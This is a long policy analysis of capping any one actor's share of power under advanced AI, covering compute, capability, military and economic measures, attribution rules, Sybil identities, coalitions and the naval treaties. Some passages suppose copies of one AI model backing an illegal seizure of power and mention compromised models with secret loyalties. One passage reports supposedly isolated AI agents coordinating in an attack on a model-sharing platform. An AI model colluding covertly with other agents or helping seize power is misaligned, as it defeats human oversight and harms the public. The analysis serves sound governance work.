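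Suppose each actor has a 10% chance of having good values, independently of the others. If one actor holds all the power, there is a 10% chance that it has good values. If three actors hold equal shares, there is a 27% chance that at least one is good, and with ten equal actors the chance is 65%. But the average share of power in good hands is 10% in all three cases. Dividing power makes it less likely that good actors hold none of it, and also less likely that they hold all of it.

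The argument therefore works only if a good actor with a third of the power can achieve more than a third of what it could achieve with all of it. It might, because it might be able to persuade the others, which would be impossible if a single ruler had silenced it. It could also trade with them, giving up things it cared little about in return for what it cared about most. But having more actors also makes it more likely that at least one is monstrous. If each of ten actors had a 10% chance of being monstrous, there would be a 65% chance that at least one was. That actor could do terrible things with its own share of power, or threaten to do them unless the others met its demands. Moral diversity is worth much more if the actors can stop such behaviour.

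Moral diversity supports a share cap more directly than the other grounds do, and the cap could apply to states and AI systems as well as people. It would have to limit the share of power guided by any one set of values, as well as the share held by any one owner, because separate companies whose models had all learned nearly the same values would provide little protection against a shared mistake.

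## What should a cap measure?

Because inspectors can't measure power directly, a cap would have to limit something that usually goes with it, such as chips owned, compute used, model capability, military force, economic output or decision authority. An actor that wanted more power would then look for a way to get it without raising the measured amount. Chips are the easiest to count. Decision authority, meaning who gets to decide what happens, is closest to what people fear and probably the hardest to measure.

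### Chips owned

A cap on chips would limit each actor's share of the world's AI hardware. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* lists 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the rest of the G7 as of October 2025. On these figures, the United States has 78% of the total. To reach one third, it would have to cut its holdings by 86%, to 155,000, if nobody else's changed. If it kept all its chips, the others' combined holdings would have to grow about sevenfold, from 310,000 to 2.16 million.

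The American cut would also put China in breach, because China's 231,000 would then be half of a much smaller total. If no one else grew, both countries would have to come down to 79,000 to comply, a cut of 93% for the United States and 66% for China. A rule aimed at the leader could therefore force the runner-up to give up most of its chips too.

Newer estimates make the cap somewhat easier to meet. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the United States' share at 72%. To meet the cap from there, the United States would have to cut by 81%, or the others would have to grow about fivefold. If the United States made the cut, China's share would rise from about 10% to 24%, and China would not have to cut anything.

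The sources disagree far more about the total. The *Blueprint* counts add up to 1.4 million H100-equivalents, whereas Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts world capacity at 17.1 million. The first figure is probably smaller because it covers only known large clusters. A treaty would have to specify whose count to use as well as the limit.

An actor could also get stronger without adding to its count of H100-equivalents by choosing chips that are good at things the count ignores. The count reflects only 8-bit operations, but running AI agents also depends on memory and on how quickly chips exchange data. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. The average H100-equivalent therefore became about 1.8 times as useful for running agents.

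Measuring chip ownership also misses power further up the supply chain. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares the stages of AI production using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of suppliers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American regulators consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Cloud computing scores 1,410 and the use of frontier models about 1,150. But advanced chip packaging scores 8,100, because one company does close to 90% of it. The machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000, because one company makes them all. That company could own no AI chips and still greatly influence who gets them. Akimitsu points out that the danger is losing the supply altogether, since even a steep price rise for one of these inputs barely changes the cost of the finished product.

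If every stage had a one-third cap on each supplier's share, some suppliers would exceed it from the start. The highest concentration score the cap permits is 3,333, reached when three suppliers have equal shares. High-bandwidth memory comes from three firms and scores 4,174, so the largest must have at least 42% of the market. Packaging and chip-printing machines are much further over the limit, and bringing them under it would mean building up rival suppliers.

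### Compute used

Counting the computation each actor uses would cover companies that rent their chips, as most frontier developers do. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) describes a cap on the number of operations an actor may perform in a set period, for example 10^21 a month. A share cap would instead allow each actor a fraction of all the operations performed that month. An actor could stay under it by leaving chips idle until a crisis. The count would also reset every month, even though the actor would keep the models it had already trained.

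A cap's effect also depends on what total the share is measured against. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to the frontier labs. OpenAI was using less than 9% of the world total at the end of 2025, so a cap of one-third of all AI compute would not have limited it, even if it had been doing most of the world's frontier training. A cap on frontier training alone would be more relevant, but someone would have to decide which training runs count.

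Even a perfect count of operations would miss differences in how well actors use them. Barnett cites an estimate that, as algorithms improve, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year. Suppose three actors each use a third of the world's compute, and one has algorithms a year ahead of the others. Its compute then does three times as much as either of theirs, so it has 60% of the effective total (three parts of five). With a two-year lead, it has 82% (nine parts of eleven). An inspector would still record a third for each actor. These figures are rough, because a better way to train a model doesn't necessarily reduce the compute needed to run it, but a one-year lead could clearly defeat the purpose of the cap.

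A compute cap might still prevent such leads if researchers needed a lot of compute to find better algorithms. To test this, Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he used the original publication to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how fast the hardware was. He then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under various caps.

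Either a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2 or a limit of eight H100s per actor would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computing operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though some of these needed many chips for a short test. The transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, came from experiments on a single machine with eight chips, each much slower than an H100.

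The count gives every innovation equal weight, so excluding half of them might slow progress by much more or much less than half. It also omits failed experiments, work inside closed labs and everything done after pre-training. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would probably have found ways to run their experiments with less compute. The hardware used for each innovation has roughly doubled every year. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, so strict caps could have more effect in future.

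None of this helps a share cap much. One third of the world's compute at the end of 2025 was nearly 7 million H100-equivalents, and an actor with that much could run almost any experiment. Plan A's requirement that companies publish their methods would do more to stop one of them from gaining a secret lead in algorithms. But a cap on compute will matter more once AI systems do most of the research.

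### Model capability and the missing tonnage

A cap on capability itself couldn't be set as a share, because test scores for each actor's best model don't add up to a total that could be divided among actors. A model that answers 80% of the questions isn't twice as capable as one that answers 40%. A workable rule would have to limit the gap between actors' models instead, perhaps by forbidding any actor to deploy a model more than six months ahead of its closest rivals'.

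A limit on the gap in model capability would ignore how many copies each actor runs. An actor running ten times as many copies of an equally capable model would get the same test results as its rivals. It could also keep its best model from the testers. Counting parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, would be easier than testing but much less informative. The open model OLMo 3.1 Think 32B has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4, yet Stanford HAI reports comparable results on several benchmarks, thanks to more careful selection of training data.

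*AI Dialogue with China*, from the American think tank R Street Institute, turns this into a general objection. Between the world wars, the naval powers could limit one another's battleships because they could measure tonnage. R Street argues that AI has no equivalent, since parameter counts don't track capability and a research programme that obeys a treaty looks just like one that breaks it. It concludes that the United States should talk to China but not sign a binding agreement.

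The objection is right about capability and research. It is weaker for hardware, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and Akimitsu cites earlier work describing compute as detectable and quantifiable. Tonnage was also an indirect measure of fighting power, since two ships of the same weight could differ in guns, armour and crew, but the naval treaties used it because everyone could agree on what a ton was.

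Compute differs from naval tonnage mainly in how fast it goes out of date as a measure. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a fixed amount of compute will be worth nine times as much after two years and 243 times as much after five. No navy got that much more out of a ton of steel in five years. A share cap works better than an absolute ceiling because improvements that reach everyone leave the shares unchanged, but it still fails when only one actor has them. H100-equivalents are therefore a usable measure only as long as good algorithms spread quickly.

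### Military force

A military cap could limit the number of armed robots, drones or warheads an actor has, or the number of machines one commander may direct. It would miss cyberattacks, the quality of the weapons, and civilian robots that their owner could arm later. An actor could also stay under the limit while building factories able to double its forces in a month.

Small differences in numbers can also matter more than they seem to. In the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out a simple model of a battle in which everyone can aim at everyone else. If two forces, A and B, are equally good, each loses members at a rate proportional to the size of the other:

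dA/dt = −kB and dB/dt = −kA

A² − B² therefore stays constant throughout the battle, so a force's strength depends on the square of its numbers. If one side has 60 units and the other has 40, the larger side has 1.5 times as many units but 2.25 times the strength (3,600 to 1,600). If they fight to the end, the larger side destroys all 40 opposing units and still has about 45 of its own, the square root of 3,600 − 1,600. The smaller side would need units 2.25 times as effective to make the fight even.

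The same model can help in choosing a cap. A leader with less than half of all forces would lose to everyone else combined, but it might fight its rivals one at a time. It would beat two equal rivals in turn if it had more than about 41% of all forces. This threshold falls as the rest of the world becomes more divided, to one third with four equal rivals and a quarter with nine. A one-third cap would therefore be low enough if there were a few large powers, but too high if there were one large power and many small ones, unless the small ones could be relied on to fight together.

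The square law fits some battles fairly well and others badly. Terrain, surprise and supply often matter more than numbers, and a larger force gains less from its size when its units can't all reach the enemy at once. The law might fit swarms of similar drones better than it fit infantry, though nobody has much evidence about large battles between such swarms.

### Economic output

An economic cap would limit an actor's share of world output, usually measured by GDP. Governments already publish GDP figures. But an actor could gain power without increasing its share of GDP by spending less on consumer goods and more on robots and weapons.

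Output is still worth watching because a country might come to dominate the world just by growing, without attacking other countries. Davidson explains how in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). For most of recent history, rich countries have grown at roughly steady percentage rates, so a country eight times as large as another stayed about eight times as large. Once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, a country can turn output directly into more labour, which produces more output, so its growth rate may rise with its size. Davidson's illustrative equation is Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. In this equation, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms.

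Suppose one country starts with an output of 60, the rest of the world starts with 40, and they don't trade. By the time the country's output has doubled to 120, the rest of the world's has reached only 60. When the country reaches 6,000, the rest of the world is at about 118, and the country's share of total output has risen from 60% to 98%.

Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The other countries could trade with one another and grow like a single economy, so the leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow them. The United States has about a quarter. But Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

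No country makes everything it needs, and cutting off trade in chip-making equipment, for example, would be expensive. Davidson answers that a temporary loss of output might seem minor if the economy were doubling every year or faster. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw unless it got terms that preserved its advantage.

Davidson finds it harder to answer the objection that countries which are behind can copy the leader. Companies in the leading country would want to sell AI services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. A German firm might use an American AI system to learn how to build better robots in its existing factory, and those robots would be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block many profitable sales. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the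 rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version of this is a group of American allies extending today's export controls against authoritarian countries.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects much less copying, because if AI systems do all the sensitive research, no human employees will be left to leak it or spy on it. The commenter thinks a lead of years, or perhaps months, could then be enough even for a small country. The commenter seems too confident that products sold around the world would stay secret, but the argument is a good reason not to rely on copying to keep shares even.

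A company could do the same. In Davidson's example, it gains a monopoly on frontier AI and acquires $1 trillion of machinery that can reproduce itself. If the machinery doubled every month, it would be worth $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion of physical capital in the rest of the world. Davidson first thought doubling that fast was unlikely, but later added that it looked more plausible if AI had by then improved far beyond human level.

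A cap on weapons would do nothing about growth of this kind. A cap on compute would slow it, since the country would need compute to run its AI workers. A cap on output would address it directly, and for this cap at least there is a reason to choose a particular number, because the danger in Davidson's model starts at half of world output. A one-third limit on each country would leave a margin, unless two countries at the limit joined forces. It would also require someone to tell a peaceful country to stop getting richer, which would be very hard to justify to its people.

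### Decision authority

A cap on decision authority would limit the fraction of important decisions that one person or AI model can determine. An inspector could measure this fraction by taking all the decisions of one kind in a year, such as weapons releases or approvals of budgets above $10 million, and counting how many a given actor could have decided regardless of what the other people involved wanted. If a general can order 300 of 1,000 weapons releases alone and needs a second officer's consent for the rest, the general determines 30% of them.

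A member's share of the votes is a poor substitute for this measure. The United States would have 52% of the votes in Forethought's proposed AGI project but would determine every ordinary decision. In the original European Economic Community, by contrast, Luxembourg had one of the 17 votes in the Council of Ministers (6%), but its vote could never change the outcome when 12 votes were needed, as they usually were for major decisions. The other five members each had either two or four votes, so together they could never cast exactly the 11 votes that would have made Luxembourg's vote decisive.

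AI advice makes the measurement harder. Two officers may both have to approve a strike, but if they always follow the same model's recommendation, the model has more authority than either of them. An inspector could check this in exercises by secretly reversing the recommendation. If officers followed the reversed advice in 150 of 200 cases, the model would determine about three quarters of the outcomes. This would be an estimate, because the officers might behave differently in a real war, with less time and more at stake.

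This measure fits concerns about coups and domination better than the others, because it covers a president with a small loyal robot army as well as a country with most of the world's chips. But it doesn't account for how important each decision is. An actor could determine 20% of budget approvals every year, but those approvals could come to include the largest budgets. The actor could also gain influence by choosing which options come up for approval.

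A limit of one third is too high for the gravest decisions. A leader who could launch a third of a country's nuclear weapons alone would still have far too much power. The limit there should be zero, which means that at least two independent people must agree to every launch. The limit can be higher for budgets and contracts, since other people can usually reverse a bad decision later.

Combining the measures in one index wouldn't avoid these problems, because somebody would have to choose the weights. Consider a country with 72% of the world's compute and 10% of its armed robots. If each counts for half, its score is 41% and it breaches a one-third cap. If compute counts for a third and robots for two thirds, its score is 31% and it complies. Each country would argue for the weights that suited it. Separate limits would be easier to agree on and explain, with a cap on each state's share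 of compute and strict limits on the decision authority of anyone who commands armed machines.

### Growth and purchase

Drafters would also have to decide whether the cap applies to every increase in an actor's share or only to some. American banking law limits only growth through buying other banks. Since 1994, regulators have generally been unable to approve an interstate merger that would give one bank more than 10% of the country's deposits. A bank that passes 10% by attracting more customers doesn't break this rule. In 2023, regulators let JPMorgan Chase buy First Republic even though JPMorgan was already above the limit, because the law makes an exception for failing banks.

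A limit on mergers is less burdensome than a full share cap. It never forces an actor to sell anything, even if the actor's share rises because a rival has collapsed, and it doesn't punish a company for being good at its work. But it would have done very little to prevent concentration in AI so far. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle increased their combined share of the world's AI compute from 63% to 71% between early 2024 and the end of 2025. They did this mainly by buying new chips, which the limit would have allowed.

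The exception for failing banks would also be risky in AI. If a large developer went bankrupt, the leading developer might well be the company best able to take over its data centres and staff at short notice. A government worried about losing them to a foreign buyer would be tempted to allow the sale.

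## Who counts as one actor?

An owner can often evade a limit on holdings by putting the excess in someone else's name. In the fourth century BC, a Roman law barred anyone from possessing more than 500 iugera of land (about 125 hectares), according to Livy's *Periochae 6-10*. The law's reputed author, Gaius Licinius Stolo, soon broke it. According to Livy's *Ab urbe condita* (1912 translation), Licinius released his son from his legal authority so that the son could hold land himself. Together they held 1,000 iugera, which could be counted on paper as 500 each. A prosecutor charged Licinius with violating his own law, and he was fined 10,000 asses (bronze coins).

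Indian states had the same trouble with ceilings on farmland. From 1955 to 1971 the ceilings applied to individuals. Landowners who saw the laws coming divided their estates and made sham transfers to nominal (*benami*) owners, as Ashokvardhan describes in *Ceiling Laws in India* (2005). In 1972 the states' chief ministers agreed that a couple and their young children should share one ceiling. Anyone who had transferred land after 24 January 1971 would have to prove that the transfer was genuine. But each adult son still got his own ceiling, so where the limit was 54 acres, a couple with three grown sons could keep 216. The book's foreword lists this rule first among the reasons the ceilings never redistributed much land.

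Drafters of an AI cap could copy the rule about transfers. A company that sold half its chips to a new firm while governments were negotiating the cap would then have to prove that the buyer was independent.

### Ownership, influence and agreement

An attribution rule determines whose total a holding counts toward when different actors own, control and use it. American futures markets have a well-developed one because regulators limit how large a position any one trader may hold. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) generally requires traders to add up all the positions they control and all those in accounts where they own 10% or more. They also have to include the positions of anyone they work with under an agreement, even an implied one.

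European merger law uses a broader test of control. One company controls another if it could exercise decisive influence over it, whether through shares, contracts or any other means. A minority shareholder that can veto the budget and the choice of senior managers may qualify, even if it has never used the veto. This test therefore fits the republican concern with unused power better than a fixed ownership threshold does.

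Company law also groups shareholders who act in concert, usually meaning they have agreed to use their votes together. L'Oréal's *2025 Universal Registration Document* puts the Bettencourt Meyers family's stake at 34.79% and Nestlé's at 20.16%, or almost 55% between them. They had an agreement from 2004 and have not counted as acting in concert since it expired. On these figures, a cap that used this test would treat them as one actor with a majority during the agreement and as two much smaller actors afterwards, even if neither had sold a share. Partners who had worked together for years could let their agreement lapse and keep acting together out of habit.

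### One data centre, four controllers

Suppose a cloud provider owns a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents. It uses 20,000 for its own work and rents 80,000 to a model developer. The developer trains models on 50,000 of these and uses the other 30,000 to run AI agents for a customer, who gives the agents their tasks. The host government can close the site or, in an emergency, take it over. Each actor's holding depends on the attribution rule:

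| What counts | Cloud provider | Developer | Customer | Host government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owning the chips | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Directing their work now | 20,000 | 50,000 | 30,000 | 0 |
| Being able to direct or stop their work | 100,000 | 80,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |

An ownership rule would miss the developer, along with most other frontier developers, because they don't own the chips they use. A rule about current use would miss the government until it took over. The broadest rule would catch everyone but would count 310,000 H100-equivalents at a site that has 100,000. This double counting is harmless if the world total still counts each chip once, though people would have to get used to shares that add up to more than 100%.

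The broadest rule also treats stopping work the same as directing it. A provider that can cut off the power has a strong bargaining position, but it can't make the developer's agents fight for it. The host government's emergency powers are more worrying because they might let it give the agents new orders. A sensible cap would probably count each chip toward everyone who could direct its work, and cover the ability to switch chips off in a separate rule.

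Ownership links between the companies would complicate the count further. If the provider also owned 15% of the developer, then under a 10% threshold like the one for futures, it would have to count the developer's compute at every other site. If three cloud companies each owned 15%, all three would have to count it. Under a decisive-influence test, only companies that could steer the developer would have to count its compute. This is more accurate, but it requires an inspector to read the contracts and argue about what they mean.

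### Copies of one model

These legal tests assume that people make the decisions, and that people who act together have usually talked to one another. But copies of one AI model might act alike without any agreement or orders, because they have the same training.

Suppose three companies each run a third of the world's AI, and any given model has a 5% chance of backing an illegal seizure of power. If they use three unrelated models, the chance that at least two of the three back it is about 0.7%. If they all use copies of one model that reacts the same way everywhere, the chance is 5%. With real copies, the chance would fall in between, because their instructions and information would differ.

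Futures regulators have tried to solve a similar problem. The CFTC's amended rules required traders to combine positions in accounts or funds with "substantially identical trading strategies", according to *CFTC Adopts Amended Position Limit Aggregation Rules* (Monson and Liabo, 2017). Investors objected that the requirement was vague and would apply even to people who neither controlled the funds nor knew their holdings. CFTC staff then narrowed it to deliberate attempts to evade the limits, and extended that relief in 2019, the National Law Review reports. Intent is a poor test for AI, because copies that fail in the same way are dangerous even if nobody intended the failure.

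But similar behaviour isn't always a reason to count copies together. If two models both refuse illegal orders, nobody should penalise their owners for it. Inspectors would learn more from situations where the copies could gain something at their owners' expense. If copies in three companies all took such an opportunity in ways that helped one another, inspectors should treat them as one actor.

An easier first step is to find out who can retrain or update the model. A developer that can change every copy overnight controls them all for the purposes of a cap, whoever owns the chips they run on. This test doesn't work for a model that anyone can download, because its developer can't recall or alter the copies. Counting everyone who runs such a model as one actor would group a hospital with an army. It would make more sense to limit how much of a country's critical work may depend on one model.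 Forethought makes a similar recommendation, that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

Secret loyalties could defeat even that precaution, because several apparently independent providers might have built on the same compromised system.

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue that certain advanced AI systems already work as centres of power, and that governments should treat them as a fourth kind of actor beside people, states and enterprises. Their argument is based on what the systems do, and they don't claim that the systems are persons. Anyone applying a cap to these systems would still have to decide whether a thousand copies of one system count as one actor or a thousand.

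### One party posing as many

New agents also cost very little. Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of systems better than top human experts. Anyone with access to a small fraction of these copies could set up thousands of companies, each with its own accounts, correspondence and apparently independent management.

Computer scientists call the forging of many identities a Sybil attack. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that strangers on a network can't reliably rule it out without a trusted authority to certify who is who. This is true even if every message arrives and nobody can break the encryption, because each participant sees only messages, and one machine can send messages under many names.

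The participants might try to check identities themselves by setting each one a computing puzzle that takes a lot of work. Douceur proves that this fails in several ways:

- A cheat with 300 times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as 300 participants.
- If the tests don't all happen at once, the cheat can solve one puzzle, free up the machine and solve the next under a new name, without limit.
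- If participants accept anyone whom enough others vouch for, a large enough group of cheats can vouch for any number of invented newcomers.
- If honest participants test newcomers at different times, even a weak cheat can multiply. With 1,000 honest participants and a rule that 50 must vouch for each newcomer, it can get 20 identities accepted.

The puzzles work only if everyone has nearly equal resources and everyone tests everyone else at the same time, which Douceur considers unrealistic in a large system. A share cap can't assume equal resources, because it exists to find the actors who have much more than others. An owner with 60% of the world's compute could pass the test as three owners with 20% each, because the puzzles would prove only that the chips existed, not that they had different owners.

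The result applies to strangers who meet only through messages, so it matters less for states. Everyone knows roughly how many states there are, and no state can quickly create another. Companies are harder to count because registering one is cheap, and AI agents are the hardest to count. Inspectors could visit data centres and trace who paid for the chips, but somebody would still have to keep the official list of actors, and that role would carry considerable power.

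Isolating agents may not make them independent either. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the AI evaluator METR, found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had coordinated in the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Majorities made of capped actors

Actors that really are separate can still join forces openly. Two actors at a one-third cap together have two thirds of the total. Exceeding half takes at least three actors with a 20% cap and at least six with a 10% cap, because five would have exactly half.

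A lower cap makes it harder to organise a majority for a takeover if few actors want to join. Suppose each actor has a 20% chance of being willing, independently of the others. The chance that a majority is willing is about 10% with three equal actors, 6% with five and 0.6% with ten. This advantage disappears if their decisions aren't independent, for example because they all take advice from the same model. It also shrinks if each actor is more likely to be willing. At a 50% chance each, a majority is willing half the time with three or five actors and 38% of the time with ten.

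An actor's share can also be a misleading guide to its influence in a coalition. The Banzhaf index measures how often an actor determines whether a coalition wins. It is the number of winning coalitions that would lose if the actor left, divided by the sum of those numbers for all actors.

Suppose four actors, A, B, C and D, hold 40%, 20%, 20% and 20% of the resources, and a coalition needs more than half to win. Six winning coalitions would lose if A left, three in which A has one partner and three in which it has two. Only two would lose if B left: A with B, and B with C and D. The same count holds for C and for D. The total is twelve, so A has half the voting power with 40% of the resources, and the others have a sixth each.

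If A were cut to one third and the other three shared the rest equally, A would still have half the voting power. The others would have about 22% each, so A could win with any one of them, and they could win without A only by all uniting. The same holds whenever A's share is above 25% and below 50%. A's voting power becomes equal to each of the others' only when its share is 25%.

Alliances among the weaker actors have a larger effect. If C and D always act together, A has a share of 40, C and D have 40 between them, and B has 20. Any two of these three blocs can win, so each has a third of the voting power. A's power falls from a half to a third, C and D's combined power stays at a third, and B's power doubles even though B has done nothing.

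The index treats every coalition as equally likely, but actors that hate each other won't combine just because their joint share would be enough to win. It also describes voting better than armed conflict. Still, it shows that a seemingly strict cap may not weaken the leader's bargaining position at all.

### Why a coalition might spare its victim

*The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power* (Wagner, 1986) explains why a majority coalition might not destroy everyone else and divide up their resources, even though in theory it could. In Wagner's model, states seize resources from one another, and any state with more than half the total can defeat all the rest.

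Suppose three states each have a third of all resources, and A and B attack C. If they split C equally, each ends up with half the total and neither can defeat the other. But if A absorbs its conquests faster and gets past half, it can defeat B. B therefore has a reason to change sides before A reaches that point, and C survives with whatever it has left. That amount depends on how fast A absorbs resources and how fast B can redirect its forces. Wagner suggests the American and Soviet quarrel over dividing Germany as a possible example.

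C might also save itself by giving A just enough to bring A's share to half. Wagner credits Robert Powell and Emerson Niou with pointing this out. A would then have 50%, B 33% and C 17%. B could not safely let A take anything more from C, so it would have to defend C. This works only if B has no chance to make a counter-offer before the transfer is complete. A one-third cap would forbid the transfer because it would leave A with half.

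Wagner finds that systems of two to five states can be stable, meaning that no state is eliminated, and that three is the most stable number. This is mildly encouraging for a one-third cap. He also finds that stability may fall when states can make binding agreements, because a third state's survival depends on the other two being unable to trust each other. Inspections that assure rivals that everyone is keeping to a cap might also help two of them trust each other enough to carve up the third.

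*The Balance of Power* (Ordeshook, Niou and Rose, 1989) distinguishes two kinds of stability. A system is stable if no state risks losing its sovereignty, and resources are stable if states' shares change only because some economies grow faster than others. A share cap demands more than stable resources, because it also limits shares that grow peacefully.

In their theory, a state's safety depends on whether it is essential, meaning that it could turn some losing coalition into a winning one. A state with no Banzhaf power isn't essential. If three large states have 31% each and a small one has 7%, any two large states can win and the small one never makes a difference, so nobody needs to keep it alive. The large states could eliminate it and divide its 7% equally without breaking a one-third cap, since each would finish with exactly one third.

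Real small states have better protection than this. Some have nuclear weapons or difficult terrain, and the losses from conquering them may exceed the gains. The historical evidence is also mixed. In *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, Powell (1996) notes that some studies find an even distribution of power more stable, while others find more stability when one side predominates.

### Three ways to treat an alliance

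One option is to count an alliance as a single actor, but this would be very hard on NATO. Even if the United States had already cut its compute to one third of the world total, the alliance would breach the cap as soon as any other member owned a chip. The United States would have to cut further, or its allies would have to leave. Small countries threatened by a large neighbour would suffer most. If the neighbour had 33% and five countries around it had 8% each, they could match it only by uniting, and their combined 40% would be illegal. The rule would favour large states over alliances of smaller ones, and it would encourage the smaller states to keep their alliances secret.

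If a cap treated actors as one only when they were under common control, most alliances could continue. NATO members would count separately, because each government commands its own forces and decides for itself what help to give an ally under attack. Forces that one member could direct on another's behalf would be an exception. If a small ally's drones ran on an American model that the US government could retrain at will, those drones should count toward the American total. The rule's weakness is that two actors with a third of the power each could lawfully combine and overpower everyone else.

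A cap could also limit coalitions directly, in addition to their members, but alliances can change much faster than treaties. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, limited the weapons of two alliances. As the Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty* explains, NATO and the Warsaw Pact could each have 20,000 tanks in the treaty area, with similar limits on four other kinds of weapon, and no single state could have more than a third of the total. Each alliance divided its allowance among its members. The Warsaw Pact soon collapsed. In 1999 negotiators agreed on a revised treaty that set limits for individual countries instead, RFE/RL reports. The revised treaty never came into force, so the original limits were still defined by two alliances after one had ceased to exist.

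A coalition cap of, say, 45% would prevent any alliance from holding a majority. With the United States at one third, NATO's other members could have about 12% between them, and the alliance could admit a new country only if its combined share stayed within the cap. But in a world of three equal powers, no two could form an alliance, even to stop the third from breaking the cap. An exemption for alliances against a country that broke the cap would help only if someone neutral decided which country had broken it, since an aggressor could falsely accuse its victim.

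The least bad rule therefore seems to be to count parties as one actor only when they are under common control, provided that control includes the ability to retrain or redirect someone else's AI. This rule would allow hostile coalitions, but also the defensive ones that small states would need. Drafters could add a ban on arrangements that turn an alliance into a single force, such as a joint command that could keep a member's robots fighting after its government had ordered them to stop.

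## What happened when states capped one another's forces?

Rival powers have agreed several times to numerical limits on the weapons they most feared from one another. They limited battleships in 1922, long-range nuclear missiles from 1972, and tanks and other heavy weapons in Europe from 1990. Only the European treaty restricted the share any one state could hold. All of these limits have now ended, the nuclear ones in February 2026.

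### Battleships

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were in a battleship race that many of their voters and politicians did not want to pay for. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by naming the ships he wanted each country to scrap or stop building. Three months later, five governments signed the Washington Naval Treaty. Its text, in ibiblio's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), limited capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) to 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. At these levels no navy would have more than 31% of the five powers' total tonnage, so the treaty would have satisfied a one-third share cap, although Britain and the United States together would have had 61%.

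A limit in tons works only if everyone weighs ships the same way, so the treaty defined "standard displacement" as the weight of a ship ready for sea, with its crew, ammunition, food and drinking water but without fuel or reserve boiler water. Leaving out fuel meant that a navy could build ships for long voyages without the extra fuel counting against its allowance. No new capital ship could have guns larger than 16 inches in calibre or exceed 35,000 tons, which kept navies from concentrating their tonnage in a few giant ships.

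The ceilings applied to replacement ships, so some fleets started above them. Britain kept 580,450 tons at first, about 55,000 more than its ceiling. With a few exceptions, no country could begin a new capital ship for ten years, and a replacement could enter service only when the old ship was 20 years old. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, the exceptions came from a bargain that let Japan keep its new battleship *Mutsu* in return for letting the United States finish two similar ships and Britain build two new ones.

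The treaty prohibited several ways of evading its limits. No party could sell or give a warship to another navy, build an oversized one for a foreign customer, or in wartime take over a ship that its yards were building for someone else. In peacetime, owners of merchant ships could strengthen the decks to carry 6-inch guns but could not otherwise prepare the ships to be armed. The treaty provided no inspectors and relied on each government to tell the others when it began a replacement ship and how large it would be.

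Saving money was an important reason for signing. *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023) reports that Britain's output fell by 9.7% in 1921 and that Japan's prime minister wanted to spend less on the military. Both governments also expected to lose an arms race against the richer United States. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the head of the Japanese navy, said Japan was "simply not up to it". According to The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, he also saw that a treaty would make the American fleet smaller and less threatening to Japan.

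Japan's position was better than its 60% of the American tonnage suggests. The United States and Britain agreed not to build new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific possessions, so an American fleet would have had to fight far from home. If the United States had kept half its battleships in the Atlantic, Japan would have had 315,000 tons in the Pacific against 262,500. By Lanchester's square law, counting each ton as a fighting unit, Japan would have had 1.44 times the American strength there. A cap on world shares can similarly leave an actor dominant in one region.

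The rivalry soon moved to cruisers. The Washington Naval Treaty limited them to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number, and navies built many of about that size. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to fix this because France and Italy refused to take part and the others couldn't agree on how to divide the tonnage (Somogyi and Blanton 2022, *The Washington Naval Treaty*). The London Naval Treaty of 1930 finally capped heavy cruisers at 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan.

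The treaty limited aircraft carrier tonnage from the start, but navies had so few carriers that they had plenty of room to build more. It also let each power save two capital ships from scrapping by converting them into carriers, as the United States did with *Lexington* and *Saratoga* and Japan did with *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Carriers of 10,000 tons or less didn't count toward the limit, and in 1929 Japan began a small one, *Ryūjō*. The London treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, closed that gap a year later by counting carriers of any size. In 1941, aircraft from Japanese carriers attacked the battleships that the negotiators had worked to limit.

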